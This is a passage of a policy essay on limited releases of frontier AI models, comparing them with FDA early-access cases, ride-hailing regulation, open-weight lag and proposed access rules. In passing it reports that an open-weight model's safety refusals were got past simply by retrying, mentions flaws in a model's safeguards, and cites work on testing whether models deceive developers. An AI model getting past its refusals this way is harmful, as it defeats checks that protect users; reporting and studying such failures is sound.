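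Lobbying is at least as good an explanation. AP's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026) reports that the guidance followed months of complaints from industry lobbyists close to the White House, and that some officials who enforce the vaping rules learned of it only the night before. As a candidate, Donald Trump had promised to "save" vaping, which won him support from companies, shop owners and vapers. By then, users and sellers were a political constituency, though it is unclear how much they influenced this decision.

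The courts added to the uncertainty. On August 10, an appeals court upheld the FDA's refusal of one company's candy- and fruit-flavoured vapes (Eslinger, 2026, *9th Circ. Backs FDA's Denial Of Fruit-, Candy-Flavored Vapes*). Nine days later, another appeals court ruled that the FDA's repeated refusals amounted to a rule that it should have opened to public comment (Konnath, 2026, *5th Circ. Tells FDA To 'Rethink' Rule Behind E-Cig Rejection*). The second ruling concerned refusals of more than 1.2 million products (Anderson, 2026, *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule*).

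In November, the FDA cancelled its refusals of 280 Charlie's Holdings products, citing the second ruling, according to the company's account in Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Rescinds MDOs for 280 Charlie’s Holdings Products* (2026). The agency didn't authorise the products, but their applications returned to "filed" status, one of the conditions for lenient treatment under the May guidance.

Companies have less incentive to finish a review when they can sell the product during it, because they earn money however long the review takes. A company that can't sell until the regulator decides wants a quick decision and has good reason to send complete evidence. The FDA found that many applications lacked basic information, such as a full list of ingredients. The weaker incentive would exist even if every customer could easily give up the product.

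Companies now also defend the lenient policy by pointing to products already on sale. When health groups sued to overturn it, the maker of Naked 100 asked to join the case, arguing that a reversal could push its products off shelves, according to *Vape Co. Eyes Intervention In FDA E-Cigarette Suit* (Capriel, 2026). In 2025 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that retailers that would sell a refused product may also challenge the refusal in court, even though they never applied to the FDA themselves.

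### Laboratory-developed tests

A laboratory-developed test is one that a laboratory designs and runs itself instead of buying a kit from a manufacturer. The FDA long maintained that these tests were medical devices that it could regulate, but generally chose not to enforce its rules. Laboratories didn't have to register the tests with the agency, so there is no exact count of how many came into use.

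In May 2024, the FDA issued a rule to end this policy over four years. The rule would have covered virtually all such tests, according to *Federal Court Vacates FDA Rule on Laboratory Developed Testing Services*, a statement by ACLA, the trade association that challenged the rule. But the FDA made a large exception in the rule for tests already on sale. It generally wouldn't enforce premarket review for them, partly because it feared that patients would lose tests they relied on.

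The exception is good evidence for the last part of the concern about limited release, because a regulator softened a restriction and cited existing users as a reason. It also rewarded early entry, since a laboratory that had started selling a test in 2023 would have faced a lighter burden than a rival that introduced a similar one in 2025.

A federal court in Texas struck down the rule on March 31, 2025, about a month before its first requirements were due to apply. Venable's *Federal District Court Vacates FDA’s LDT Final Rule* (2025) explains that, in the judge's view, Congress had given oversight of laboratory testing to the Medicare agency in a 1988 law. That reasoning would apply however many people used the tests, so dependence on them can't explain the FDA's defeat.

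Delay may also have hurt the agency in court. In 2024, the Supreme Court ended courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Arnold & Porter's *LDTs Are Not Devices Under the FDCA* (2025) counts the Texas ruling among the first decisions on an FDA rule since that change. If the FDA had issued its rule ten years earlier, the rule might have had a better chance, though the judge could still have found that the law clearly excluded these tests.

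### Drugs approved on early evidence

The FDA created its accelerated approval programme in 1992 so that people with serious diseases could get promising drugs sooner. A company can win approval with a surrogate measure, such as shrinking tumours, that seems reasonably likely to predict a benefit. It must then run confirmatory trials to find out whether the drug helps patients, for instance by lengthening their lives. Unlike e-cigarettes, these drugs go through a review before they are sold, but patients take them while it is still uncertain whether they help.

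Tibau, Cliff and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, followed every approval of this kind for cancer from 1992 to 2022. They counted 167 indications, or approved uses, for 113 drugs:

| Outcome by August 2024 | Uses | Share | Median time since approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 102 | 61% | 3.1 years |
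| Withdrawn | 31 | 19% | 3.8 years |
| Not yet decided | 34 | 20% | Not applicable |

So withdrawal is possible after years of use. Of the 133 uses with a final outcome, 31 (almost a quarter) were withdrawn. Of these, 12 had shown no benefit, 9 lacked confirmatory data, and 10 raised concerns about safety, effectiveness or both.

The 102 conversions don't prove that all those drugs help patients live longer or better, because some confirmatory trials also relied on surrogate measures. Some uses stayed approved for months or years after a trial had failed. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found that by August 2025, 18 of the 67 American cancer drugs still awaiting confirmation had passed the deadline for their trials. It also found that, among uses approved on trials without a comparison group and later withdrawn, approval lasted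 five years on average and more than ten in the longest case.

Drugs for other diseases may be even harder to remove. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* covers 57 uses approved between 1992 and 2018. One in five confirmatory trials failed to meet the FDA's requirements, but only one use had been withdrawn for lack of evidence that it worked, and that took more than 11 years. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one use can have several trials and a single failed trial doesn't always settle whether the drug works for that use.

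Much of the delay seems to come from slow confirmatory trials. In the Tibau study, withdrawn uses whose confirmatory trials had begun by the time of approval were withdrawn after a median of 3.8 years, compared with 7.3 years when the trials hadn't begun. With only 31 withdrawals, the difference could partly reflect other features of the drugs. But it fits the incentive already seen with e-cigarettes, since a company already selling a drug has little reason to hurry a trial that might end the sales.

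*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that, among cancer drugs that eventually won regular approval, those with large confirmed benefits got it fastest. A drug that remains unconfirmed for many years is therefore less likely to be one of the most beneficial, so real benefit to patients is a poor explanation for the longest delays.

The FDA gave bevacizumab, sold as Avastin, accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer in 2008. Later trials found a smaller effect on tumour growth than the first trial had, and no evidence that patients lived longer. The FDA proposed withdrawing the approval in December 2010, and the manufacturer, Genentech, demanded a hearing. Patients at the hearing asked officials to keep the approval, but the FDA withdrew it in November 2011.

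The drug stayed on sale for other cancers, so doctors could still prescribe it for breast cancer. This made withdrawal less disruptive for patients who believed the drug was helping them, and so easier to justify under the withdrawal threshold. It also made withdrawal less effective at ending a use the FDA considered unjustified.

Makena took much longer to remove. The FDA approved the drug in 2011 to prevent premature birth in some women at high risk, and its large confirmatory trial failed in 2019. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in 2020, but the hearing didn't take place until October 2022, and the approval ended in April 2023. Doctors and patients had a reason to defend Makena because it was the only approved drug for its purpose, but the failed trial suggested that patients would lose little benefit without it. The slow procedure accounts for at least part of the delay.

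In December 2022, after 30 years of early access, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, and replaced the formal withdrawal hearing with a faster procedure. This counts against a general rule that early use weakens oversight, because visible failures can also lead legislators to strengthen it.

### Ride-hailing and the political route

Some companies expect a conflict with regulators and plan for it. In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, Pollman and Barry (2017) give that name to businesses in which changing the law is a significant part of the plan. They describe companies that operate in legal grey areas, grow "too big to ban" and mobilise their users for political support. Their examples include Uber, Airbnb and Tesla.

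Uber launched in many cities where officials and taxi companies argued that it needed a taxi licence. The company replied that existing taxi laws didn't cover an app that connected drivers and passengers. By the time officials proposed new rules, Uber had many regular customers. Pollman and Barry explain that Uber used the support of riders and drivers as leverage over politicians and regulators. Cheap fares helped build that support. The law review article *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) cites a 2014 piece in Wired that presented Uber's price cuts as a way to become too big to ban.

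In 2015, New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed limiting the growth of ride-hailing. Uber added a feature to its app that warned customers of long waits under the plan and asked them to contact the city. The city dropped the proposal within weeks. But in 2018, when the service had far more users, New York froze most new ride-hailing licences. This suggests that having more users does not always make a service harder to regulate. By 2018, more people were also complaining about traffic and drivers' low pay, so the service's problems had become more visible.

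In Austin, by contrast, voters in 2016 rejected a proposal backed by Uber and Lyft to end the city's requirement for fingerprint checks on drivers. Both companies left, then returned a year later when the Texas legislature overrode the city's rules. Collier, Dubal and Carter study this kind of conflict across city governments, state legislatures and courts in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*. A company that loses in one of these venues can try another, even if its customers don't depend on it.

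Most riders could have gone back to taxis, buses or their own cars, and supported Uber mainly because they liked it. Many drivers had more to lose, because they needed the income and may have borrowed money for a car. Popularity among riders and dependence among drivers can produce the same political pressure. A regulator could make drivers less dependent by helping them find other work, but that wouldn't make Uber less popular with riders.

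Rules that change after a product becomes popular aren't necessarily worse. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* argues that conflict between a new product and existing law can create overlooked opportunities for democratic feedback. If a city's old taxi laws mainly protected licence holders from competition, officials could learn something useful about what residents wanted by seeing how widely they used Uber. This argument is weaker when much of the harm falls on people who don't use the product.

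### Telling dependence apart from other causes

One way to isolate the effect of users' dependence is to imagine that every user could have switched to an equally good alternative for free. The Texas court would still have struck down the rule on laboratory tests, and the appeals court that ruled for vaping companies in August would still have objected to the FDA's procedure. But the FDA would have had no reason to exempt existing tests for fear that patients would lose them, and Zeller would have had no reason to warn about former smokers.

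Dependence therefore seems to have influenced how regulators designed and timed restrictions more than whether the restrictions survived in court. This conclusion is tentative because officials rarely explain every reason for a decision, and they may find it easier to cite patients' needs than to admit that they fear a powerful industry.

Early access can weaken control even when dependence plays no part. Sales bring in money for lawyers and lobbyists, and shops that stock a product gain a reason to defend it. A company still waiting for permission to sell has fewer allies. So even where lobbying and litigation, rather than dependence, explain why control weakened, early access may have contributed to them.

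The choice of cases also exaggerates the problem. Researchers and journalists write more about products that regulators struggled to control than about products that disappeared quietly. Suppose 100 products come into use before review and 10 of them prove very hard to withdraw. If all 10 become famous but only 5 of the others do, two-thirds of the famous products will have been very hard to withdraw, compared with one in ten of all the products.

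This warning applies to famous cases like e-cigarettes and ride-hailing. The figures on cancer drugs are more reliable because Tibau and colleagues included every use that met their criteria, well known or not. But those figures can't show how much early use itself mattered. That would require comparing similar drugs, some of which doctors could prescribe before the confirmatory trials and some only afterwards.

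### What carries over to AI

Withdrawing an AI model can also harm the customers who use it, and a regulator could do as the FDA did with laboratory tests and apply stricter rules to new models while exempting those already in use. That would favour developers whose partners had started using their models early.

AI users can also become a constituency quickly. Security experts published their letter against the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after the government's order, when hardly anyone could have depended on either model. Limited release produces fewer users than open sale, but some are unusually influential. Uber needed many riders to put pressure on a mayor, but a developer whose partners include large banks, cloud companies and government agencies may need help from only a few of them.

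Enforcement is much easier for hosted models than it was for e-cigarettes. The FDA had to deal with importers, distributors and thousands of shops, and still couldn't get the products out of stores. A developer can shut off a hosted model everywhere within hours, as Anthropic did in June. Open-weight models are closer to disposable e-cigarettes, because copies stay in use whatever the original supplier does.

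AI models also have much shorter lives than drugs. Cancer uses that were withdrawn had lasted a median of almost four years, while Mythos 5 replaced Mythos Preview after two months. Customers who expect a new model every few months have reason to keep their software easy to adapt, so losing any one model disrupts them less. But a regulator working at the FDA's pace would decide years after most customers had moved on. By then they might depend on the developer's newest model, which nobody had yet reviewed.

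## How market structure changes the outcome

The effects of a limited release depend partly on how many developers have similar models and on which customers get access first. A developer with close rivals has less time to wait for a review, but its customers can switch to a competitor if they lose access. Starting with a few partners keeps the number of users low, but those partners may be so large that much of the economy relies on them.

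### Rivalry and the length of a limited stage

Extending a limited release costs a developer sales, and competition adds to that cost if customers are hard to win back. Suppose 100 customers would each pay a developer 1 a week for 20 weeks to use a model. If the developer has no rival, delaying general availability by four weeks costs it 400. But suppose a rival releases a similar model at the start of the delay, and half the customers sign up for it and stay. The developer then loses another 800 over the remaining 16 weeks, so the same delay costs three times as much.

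If those customers could switch freely, the developer could win them back with a better model, and the delay would again cost about 400. Switching costs can therefore shorten a limited release even before customers become dependent, because each developer hurries to sign up customers who will later find it hard to leave. Many customers seem to change models easily, so developers may lose less by waiting than this example implies.

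Anthropic dropped a safety commitment in February 2026, partly because of competition. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic had accepted that it might have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, according to PC Gamer. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls the revision the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

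The new promises, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), depend on what competitors are doing:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model | Delay development and deployment until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
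| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| A close competitor with weak safeguards | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

The first two promises cover only models that could, broadly, replace all of Anthropic's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. Even for these models, the promise to delay while Anthropic is in the lead may rarely apply. The lead in general capability has changed hands about every seven weeks, so Anthropic would seldom have clear evidence that nobody else was close.

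Anthropic's reason for the change is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious developer would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a serious argument against one developer pausing on its own, but a weaker one against a longer limited release. A developer that keeps a model with 200 partners for another month can still charge for it and use it for research.

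In April 2026, Anthropic had an unusual lead in cybersecurity and waited two months before releasing a public model of the same class, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 preview lasted 13 days. This fits the idea that a leader has more freedom to wait, but two cases are little evidence, and the government influenced the second. OpenAI also postponed GPT-6.1 Astra despite strong competition, so competition did not always prevent delays.

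The evidence that rivalry widens access is clearer. In May, when Anthropic had largely left European institutions out, OpenAI gave several large European firms access to its security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. The Paypers reported that the Spanish bank BBVA was one of them. Both companies limited access to their models, but together they reached more organisations than either did alone.

Developers could reduce the pressure by agreeing to slow down together, but competition law makes that risky. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers have accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally making such an agreement. The complaint relies on public statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that coordination on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. These are allegations,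 and public support for slowing down doesn't by itself prove an agreement.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption, and that the Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt by large companies to protect their position. In Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, a senior American official is less definite, saying that enforcers need to hear more about safety collaborations before judging them. Both concerns are reasonable, because a longer limited-release stage for all companies could give overseers time but also protect the companies that are already ahead.

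### How much time a restriction buys

If an open-weight model with the same skills appears six months after a closed one, restricting the closed model delays wide access to those skills by at most six months. Estimates of this lag differ, mainly because they measure different skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects its estimates for general capability and for cybersecurity, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives its own for cybersecurity in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

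| Estimate | Skills compared | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in cybersecurity through most of 2025, so on its tests the gap narrowed. Epoch AI used different tests for its later estimate, so that estimate doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

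For each of the best open-weight models, AISI looked for the earliest closed model that performed as well. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a single flaw, GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the simulated attack weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind, and the simulated networks lacked the active defenders a real attacker might face.

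A four-month lag means that the best open-weight model matches a closed model from four months ago, not that it will match today's best closed model in four months. In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, the same as a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but Fable 5 was already at 60. Nobody can measure how long that lead will last until an open-weight model catches up. Luck can also distort the estimates, because the first model to pass a given score may have had an unusually good run. *How far behind are open models?* notes that this could favour closed models if testers run more of them, which would make the lag look longer than it is.

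This uncertainty matters most for Mythos Preview. If open-weight models took six or seven months to match it, they would have done so between early October and early November 2026. But AISI warned that its results can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jump in cyber skills that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. CAISI found GLM-5.2 less capable in cybersecurity than even Opus 4.8, which was already public.

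The lag is also partly a business decision. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer et al., 2025) describes a developer that can charge for a closed model or gain reputation from an open one. As the model's performance improves, the developer generally prefers to keep it closed, because customers will pay for it without anyone else improving it first. This helps explain why the strongest models are usually closed. But the lag could disappear at once if a leading developer published its model's parameters.

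Most limited releases in 2026 were much shorter than the four months it takes for open-weight copies to arrive, so those copies can't explain why a preview ended after two weeks. Rival closed models are a better explanation. The lag still matters for defenders, who need to finish repairs before the copies arrive. Open-source maintainers were still far behind on repairs almost seven months after Project Glasswing began.

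Repairing a flaw can even help attackers for a while. In October, Epoch AI reported that a later open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had produced working attacks on six releases of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. A head start therefore has to last until people install the repair.

Open-weight models make customers less dependent on a particular developer and can be useful in an emergency. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July attack, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But open-weight models also weaken oversight, because the developer can't monitor or block users who run their own copies. In AISI's tests, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek occasionally refused to help, but trying again was enough to get past the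 refusals. If governments withdraw hosted models without warning, customers will have more reason to choose open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw.

### Which firms and countries got access

Anthropic's first partners were mostly large American companies. Antena 3's *Mythos, AI-ul capabil de atacuri cibernetice la scară largă*, relaying Politico's reporting, says the companies in Anthropic's closest circle were all based in the United States. They included Amazon, which, according to CIO Dive, owned a minority stake in Anthropic and was its main cloud provider for some work. Another partner was Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, had also invested in Anthropic and supplied it with cloud services.

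Amazon and Google run so much of the internet that any list of critical companies would include them, so their inclusion doesn't show that Anthropic favoured its investors. Amazon's stake also didn't prevent its researchers from finding the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards that led to the June withdrawal. Britain's competition authority, the CMA, looked into both companies' investments in 2024. *UK watchdog probes Alphabet's deal with Anthropic* (The Star, 2024) describes the Alphabet inquiry. The CMA closed both inquiries that year after deciding that neither deal qualified for investigation under British merger law.

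Access among banks was especially unequal. JPMorganChase was a launch partner, and Retail Banker International reported that several American banks had access while others were still waiting. Payment Expert (2026) reported that Anthropic spent weeks in talks with European banks before the US government intervened on national security grounds. Anthropic agreed instead to brief Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, about the dangers Mythos posed to banks. Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation between countries.

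In mid-July, more than three months after the launch, only a few banks in Britain had access, and most of those were the British operations of American lenders. Seers reports in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* that the large British banks still had no date for getting it, although Anthropic had begun offering Mythos 5 outside the United States. An excluded bank still benefits when partners fix widely used software, such as a web browser, but it can't use the model to search its own code. This loss is hard to measure because the bank doesn't know which flaws it has missed.

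The exclusion also created an opening for the French developer Mistral, which began talks with European banks about a security model of its own. BNP Paribas, the largest bank in the eurozone, is helping to develop it, according to The Next Web's *BNP Paribas works with Mistral on a European answer to Anthropic’s Mythos*. If the model succeeds, European banks will depend less on American companies and on decisions made in Washington, but one more developer will have a model that can find and exploit software flaws.

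Governments had unequal access too. The British institute had tested Mythos Preview by mid-April, while Germany's cybersecurity agency had talked to Anthropic but hadn't been able to test the model. Anthropic also turned down a request from a member of a Chinese think tank, which the Chinese embassy in Washington said had nothing to do with its government. Spain asked the European Commission for more coordination on Mythos, according to Report.az's *ЕК усиливает давление на Anthropic из-за отсутствия доступа к ИИ Mythos* (2026).

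At the start of June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would be the first EU agency to get Mythos. The two sides had yet to agree on terms, including how much access to EU systems Anthropic would gain through the model, according to Diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos“*. Less than two weeks later, the American export order cut ENISA off. Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) reports that some early testers kept Mythos Preview, including the network equipment maker Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos. The Commission responded that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners, according to InfoCom's *Η Anthropic απενεργοποιεί κορυφαία AI μοντέλα μετά από εντολή των ΗΠΑ* (2026).

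Most of these banks and agencies pressed for access to a model they had never used, so dependence can't explain their requests. They feared that attackers or competitors would have better tools. A limited release encourages this fear by leaving most organisations out, so pressure to widen access can build before the first partners become dependent. Yielding to this pressure is sometimes reasonable, since excluding a bank with good security may do more harm than good.

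Competition law could in principle restrain selective access. In ProMarket, a publication about competition policy, Madhavi Singh warns that Project Glasswing could break antitrust law and calls for oversight to keep it from becoming a front for a cartel. Members that normally compete had exclusive access to a valuable product, and working together could give them opportunities to coordinate in other areas. In Anthropic's favour, the company restricted the partners to finding and fixing flaws, and by October any organisation could apply. No competition authority appears to have opened a case about who got access to Mythos.

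Selection can also harm customers that compete with the developer. The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap* reports that Anthropic asked the design companies Figma and Canva to be partners for its own design tool, then expanded the tool shortly before release until it competed directly with their products. Figma withdrew. Although this case concerns a product launch rather than early access to a frontier model, it gives partners a reason to be careful about what they reveal during a trial. If they hide how they use a model, they will also report fewer of its faults.

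### When a few customers are enough

A limited release can make many people dependent on a model that has very few direct users. Suppose 50 partners each serve 2 million people, while a public product has 100,000 customers that each serve 20. The partners serve 100 million people in total, and the public product's customers serve 2 million. If the partners build the model into payments or cloud services, withdrawing it could affect 50 times as many people as withdrawing the public product.

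Partners that all rely on one model can also all miss the same flaw. If five banks use the same model to check the same software, and the model has a 10% chance of missing a serious flaw, there is about a 10% chance that all five will miss it. If they use five different models that each have the same 10% chance but fail independently, the chance that all five will miss it is 1 in 100,000. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because developers train their models on similar data and the models may make similar mistakes.

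Withdrawal could also be easier when customers are few and large, because they can afford a second supplier and staff who know how to change systems, and a regulator can contact 50 companies much more easily than 100,000. Whether this makes up for the customers' importance is untested, since some early partners kept Mythos Preview in June.

Financial regulators already worry about banks relying on a few suppliers. The British government has designated four American cloud companies as "critical" to the financial sector, which allows financial regulators to oversee them. Rohit Dhawan, an adviser to the finance ministry, told Seers that the government could do the same for AI companies. Oversight would then depend on how much banks rely on a company, regardless of the release stage of its latest model. But this oversight would come late if regulators waited until banks relied on the company.

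### How an unused model can change the rules

A new model can affect a market even if nobody ends up using it. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) studies games in which Alice and Bob each choose an AI model to act for them. A regulator sets the market's rules, such as what each side knows about the other, whether they can exchange messages and how long they have to agree. It chooses the rules that give the fairest or most efficient result, taking into account which models Alice and Bob will pick.

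In the main example, Alice and Bob bargain over how to divide a sum of money, which loses value the longer they take. The regulator wants a fair division. An equal split scores 1, and a split of 55% to 45% scores 0.99. At first there are four models, and under the fairest rules neither side knows how much delay will cost the other. Then Alice releases a fifth model, Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Situation | Alice's model | Bob's model | Alice gets | Bob gets | Fairness |
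|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.000 |
| After the release, under the old rules | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.976 |
| After the release, under the new rules | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.990 |

If the regulator kept the old rules, Alice would use the new model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Bob would lose a fifth of what he had. The regulator therefore changes the rules so that each side knows how much the other loses from delay. Alice and Bob then both prefer older models, and nobody uses the new one. Alice still ends up with more than before and Bob with less, because the new model would have been worth using under the old rules. Shapira and colleagues call this the "Poisoned Apple" effect.

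The regulator makes the right choice in this example, since both fairness and Bob's result would be worse under the old rules. If the regulator promised never to change the rules, Alice would still gain from the release, and Bob would get 0.40 instead of 0.46.

To find out how common this is, Shapira and colleagues used an existing collection of 80,100 simulated games of bargaining, trade and persuasion, containing 587,000 decisions by 13 AI models. They took every group of two or more models, added each missing model in turn, and worked out what Alice, Bob and the regulator would do before and after each addition. This gave 53,079 comparisons for each type of game and each of the regulator's two aims.

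After 43% to 53% of these releases, the old rules were no longer the best. This figure includes cases where the new rules were only slightly better, so it doesn't mean that about half of all releases did serious harm. A release often improved the result when the regulator aimed for efficiency, but often made it worse when the regulator aimed for fairness, usually because of a model that nobody ended up using.

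A regulator might try to solve the problem by banning a model, but the power to ban one made the effect more common. The table gives the share of cases with one winner and one loser in which the regulator changed the rules and nobody used the new model:

| Game and regulator's aim | No power to ban | Power to ban one model |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, fairness | 25.0% | 40.6% |
| Trade, fairness | 12.8% | 23.3% |
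| Persuasion, efficiency | 18.3% | 35.7% |

The effect becomes more common when the regulator can ban a model, because it has more options. With five models and eight possible sets of rules, it can choose among 48 combinations of rules and bans instead of eight. A release can then lead it to choose a very different combination, which may even ban an older model instead of the new one. As the regulator can ban more models, the effect eventually becomes rarer, because it can remove most of the models Alice might threaten to use.

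A regulator with the power to restrict models can always choose to ban nothing, so for any given set of models the extra power can't lower its score for fairness or efficiency. These percentages are therefore not an argument against granting that power. However, it becomes more common for an unused model to benefit one side at the other's expense, and a regulator that cares about who gains and loses would need to include that in its aim.

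The study is evidence about simulated two-party games, not real markets. Its regulator knows how everyone will respond to each rule, which no real regulator does. Shapira and colleagues also don't model why a developer releases a model. Alice "releases" Gemini 1.5 Pro only in the sense that it joins the list, so the study doesn't show that developers could or would plan such a release. The 13 models are also old by 2026 standards, and newer ones might bargain differently.

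In the study, both sides have access to every new model, but a limited release might give access only to Alice. In the bargaining example, her threat would probably still work, because only she would use the new model under the old rules. So a partner could benefit from early access without using the model, and a regulator that tracked only use during the preview would miss that benefit.

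## Rules that keep withdrawal possible

Evidence from a limited release is useful only if someone can still stop the release when the evidence arrives. Governments and developers could protect that option by starting review earlier, keeping the number of users small, letting access expire unless it is renewed, or making sure that users can manage without the model. They have tried some of these rules, mostly in weak or voluntary forms.

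### Approval before the first use

A review that starts before anyone outside the company uses a model acts on the first link, use before formal review. State laws and the EU's AI Act already attach duties to this moment, but developers mostly have to report, not wait for permission. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a power to refuse, modelled on how the US Federal Aviation Administration approves new types of aircraft. It would cover any model that a developer plans to train with more than a set amount of computing:

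1. Before training, the developer applies for authorisation. It describes the model, the timetable and the abilities it expects, and the regulator verifies the agreed safety and security measures.

2. During training, the regulator lists what the model must satisfy before release, and the developer plans experiments to test each requirement.

3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results. If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card with the conditions of legal use and the safety measures that must continue.

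A deployment card could restrict access to 50 partners. The regulator would also set the requirements before anyone knew the results or had customers waiting. This kind of advance commitment helps when withdrawal is costly.

A developer could avoid approval by using the model only internally. Requiring approval before training makes this harder, because the developer needs permission before it has a model to use. But the regulator must then be able to detect unauthorised training, so *Certified Safe* recommends better tracking of computing power. It is also unclear how to write a complete list of requirements or design a reliable experiment for each one.

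The case for starting early has become stronger since 2024. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development.

Early approval could delay defenders. If it had held back Mythos Preview for three months, Mozilla would have repaired its browser later. The delay would have hurt open-source projects less at first, since their maintainers couldn't keep up with the reports anyway. Aircraft are also a poor guide to how long approval should take. An aircraft design may fly for decades, so a year of review takes up little of its useful life, but a frontier model may last only months.

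### Access tiers run by regulators

Toh and Jain propose that public bodies assign AI systems to three tiers. Anyone could download a learning system and use it anonymously. People using a system for research or development would face stricter checks as its abilities increased. Frontier systems would go only to vetted organisations, through hosted access that the provider can monitor and revoke.

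A system's tier depends on its abilities, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record. If these factors point to different tiers, the highest applies. A system whose safety is unproven gets the narrowest access its tier allows, or moves up a tier until the developer supplies evidence. This affects the second link, the spread of the system, because the developer has to justify each step towards wider access.

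The tiers could heavily restrict current products. Toh and Jain would move a system towards the top tier if it works for long periods with delegated authority over external actions. Fable 5 arguably fits that description, given its work on Stripe's code. Under the tiers, the public might have had no access to it, even for harmless work.

The scheme in *Certified Safe* would control whether a developer may train and deploy a model, while the tiers would control who may use it. A country could combine them by writing the tier on the deployment card. But neither scheme binds a foreign developer that publishes an open-weight model from a country without such rules. Toh and Jain suggest an international standards body for access tiers, similar to the Internet Engineering Task Force for internet protocols. The comparison is weak, because companies follow those protocols voluntarily so that their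 products can communicate, and a developer trying to win customers with an open-weight model has no similar reason to follow access tiers.

### Caps and end dates

Capping the number of users limits the total loss if a model has to be withdrawn. The cap on the GPT-5.6 preview came from a government request, and the caps in Anthropic's access tiers came from the company's own terms, so whoever set each cap could have changed it.

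One partner can pass a model's output to many others, so the regulator could also count the people who rely on the output, or bar partners from building the model into services for others during the trial. Some places in the trial should go to ordinary businesses and public services, because fifty security teams would learn little about how a model handles hospital records. A cap disadvantages those left out, such as the British banks that waited months for Mythos.

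End dates for early access address the last two links in the chain, dependence and weaker oversight. Normally a regulator has to act to end access, and users can resist. If access lapses unless someone renews it, the developer no longer benefits from delay, and partners can prepare for the end date. The EU's AI Act already sets a time limit of this kind for testing high-risk systems in real conditions.

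European drug regulation shows that end dates don't remove the pressure to continue. The EU approves some drugs on early evidence for a year at a time, which forces a yearly decision on whether to renew. In September 2023, the European Medicines Agency advised against renewing the approval of Translarna, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy that had been approved since 2014. The European Commission asked the agency to reconsider, and the approval ended only in March 2025, 18 months after the agency first advised against renewal.

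A regulator without enough staff may miss its own deadlines. According to *Certified Safe*, a 1938 American law gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962. If an AI regulator misses a renewal date, a reasonable compromise is to let existing users keep their access but admit no new ones. Ending all access would punish partners for the regulator's backlog, and letting access continue as before would make the date meaningless.

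### Making a model easier to give up

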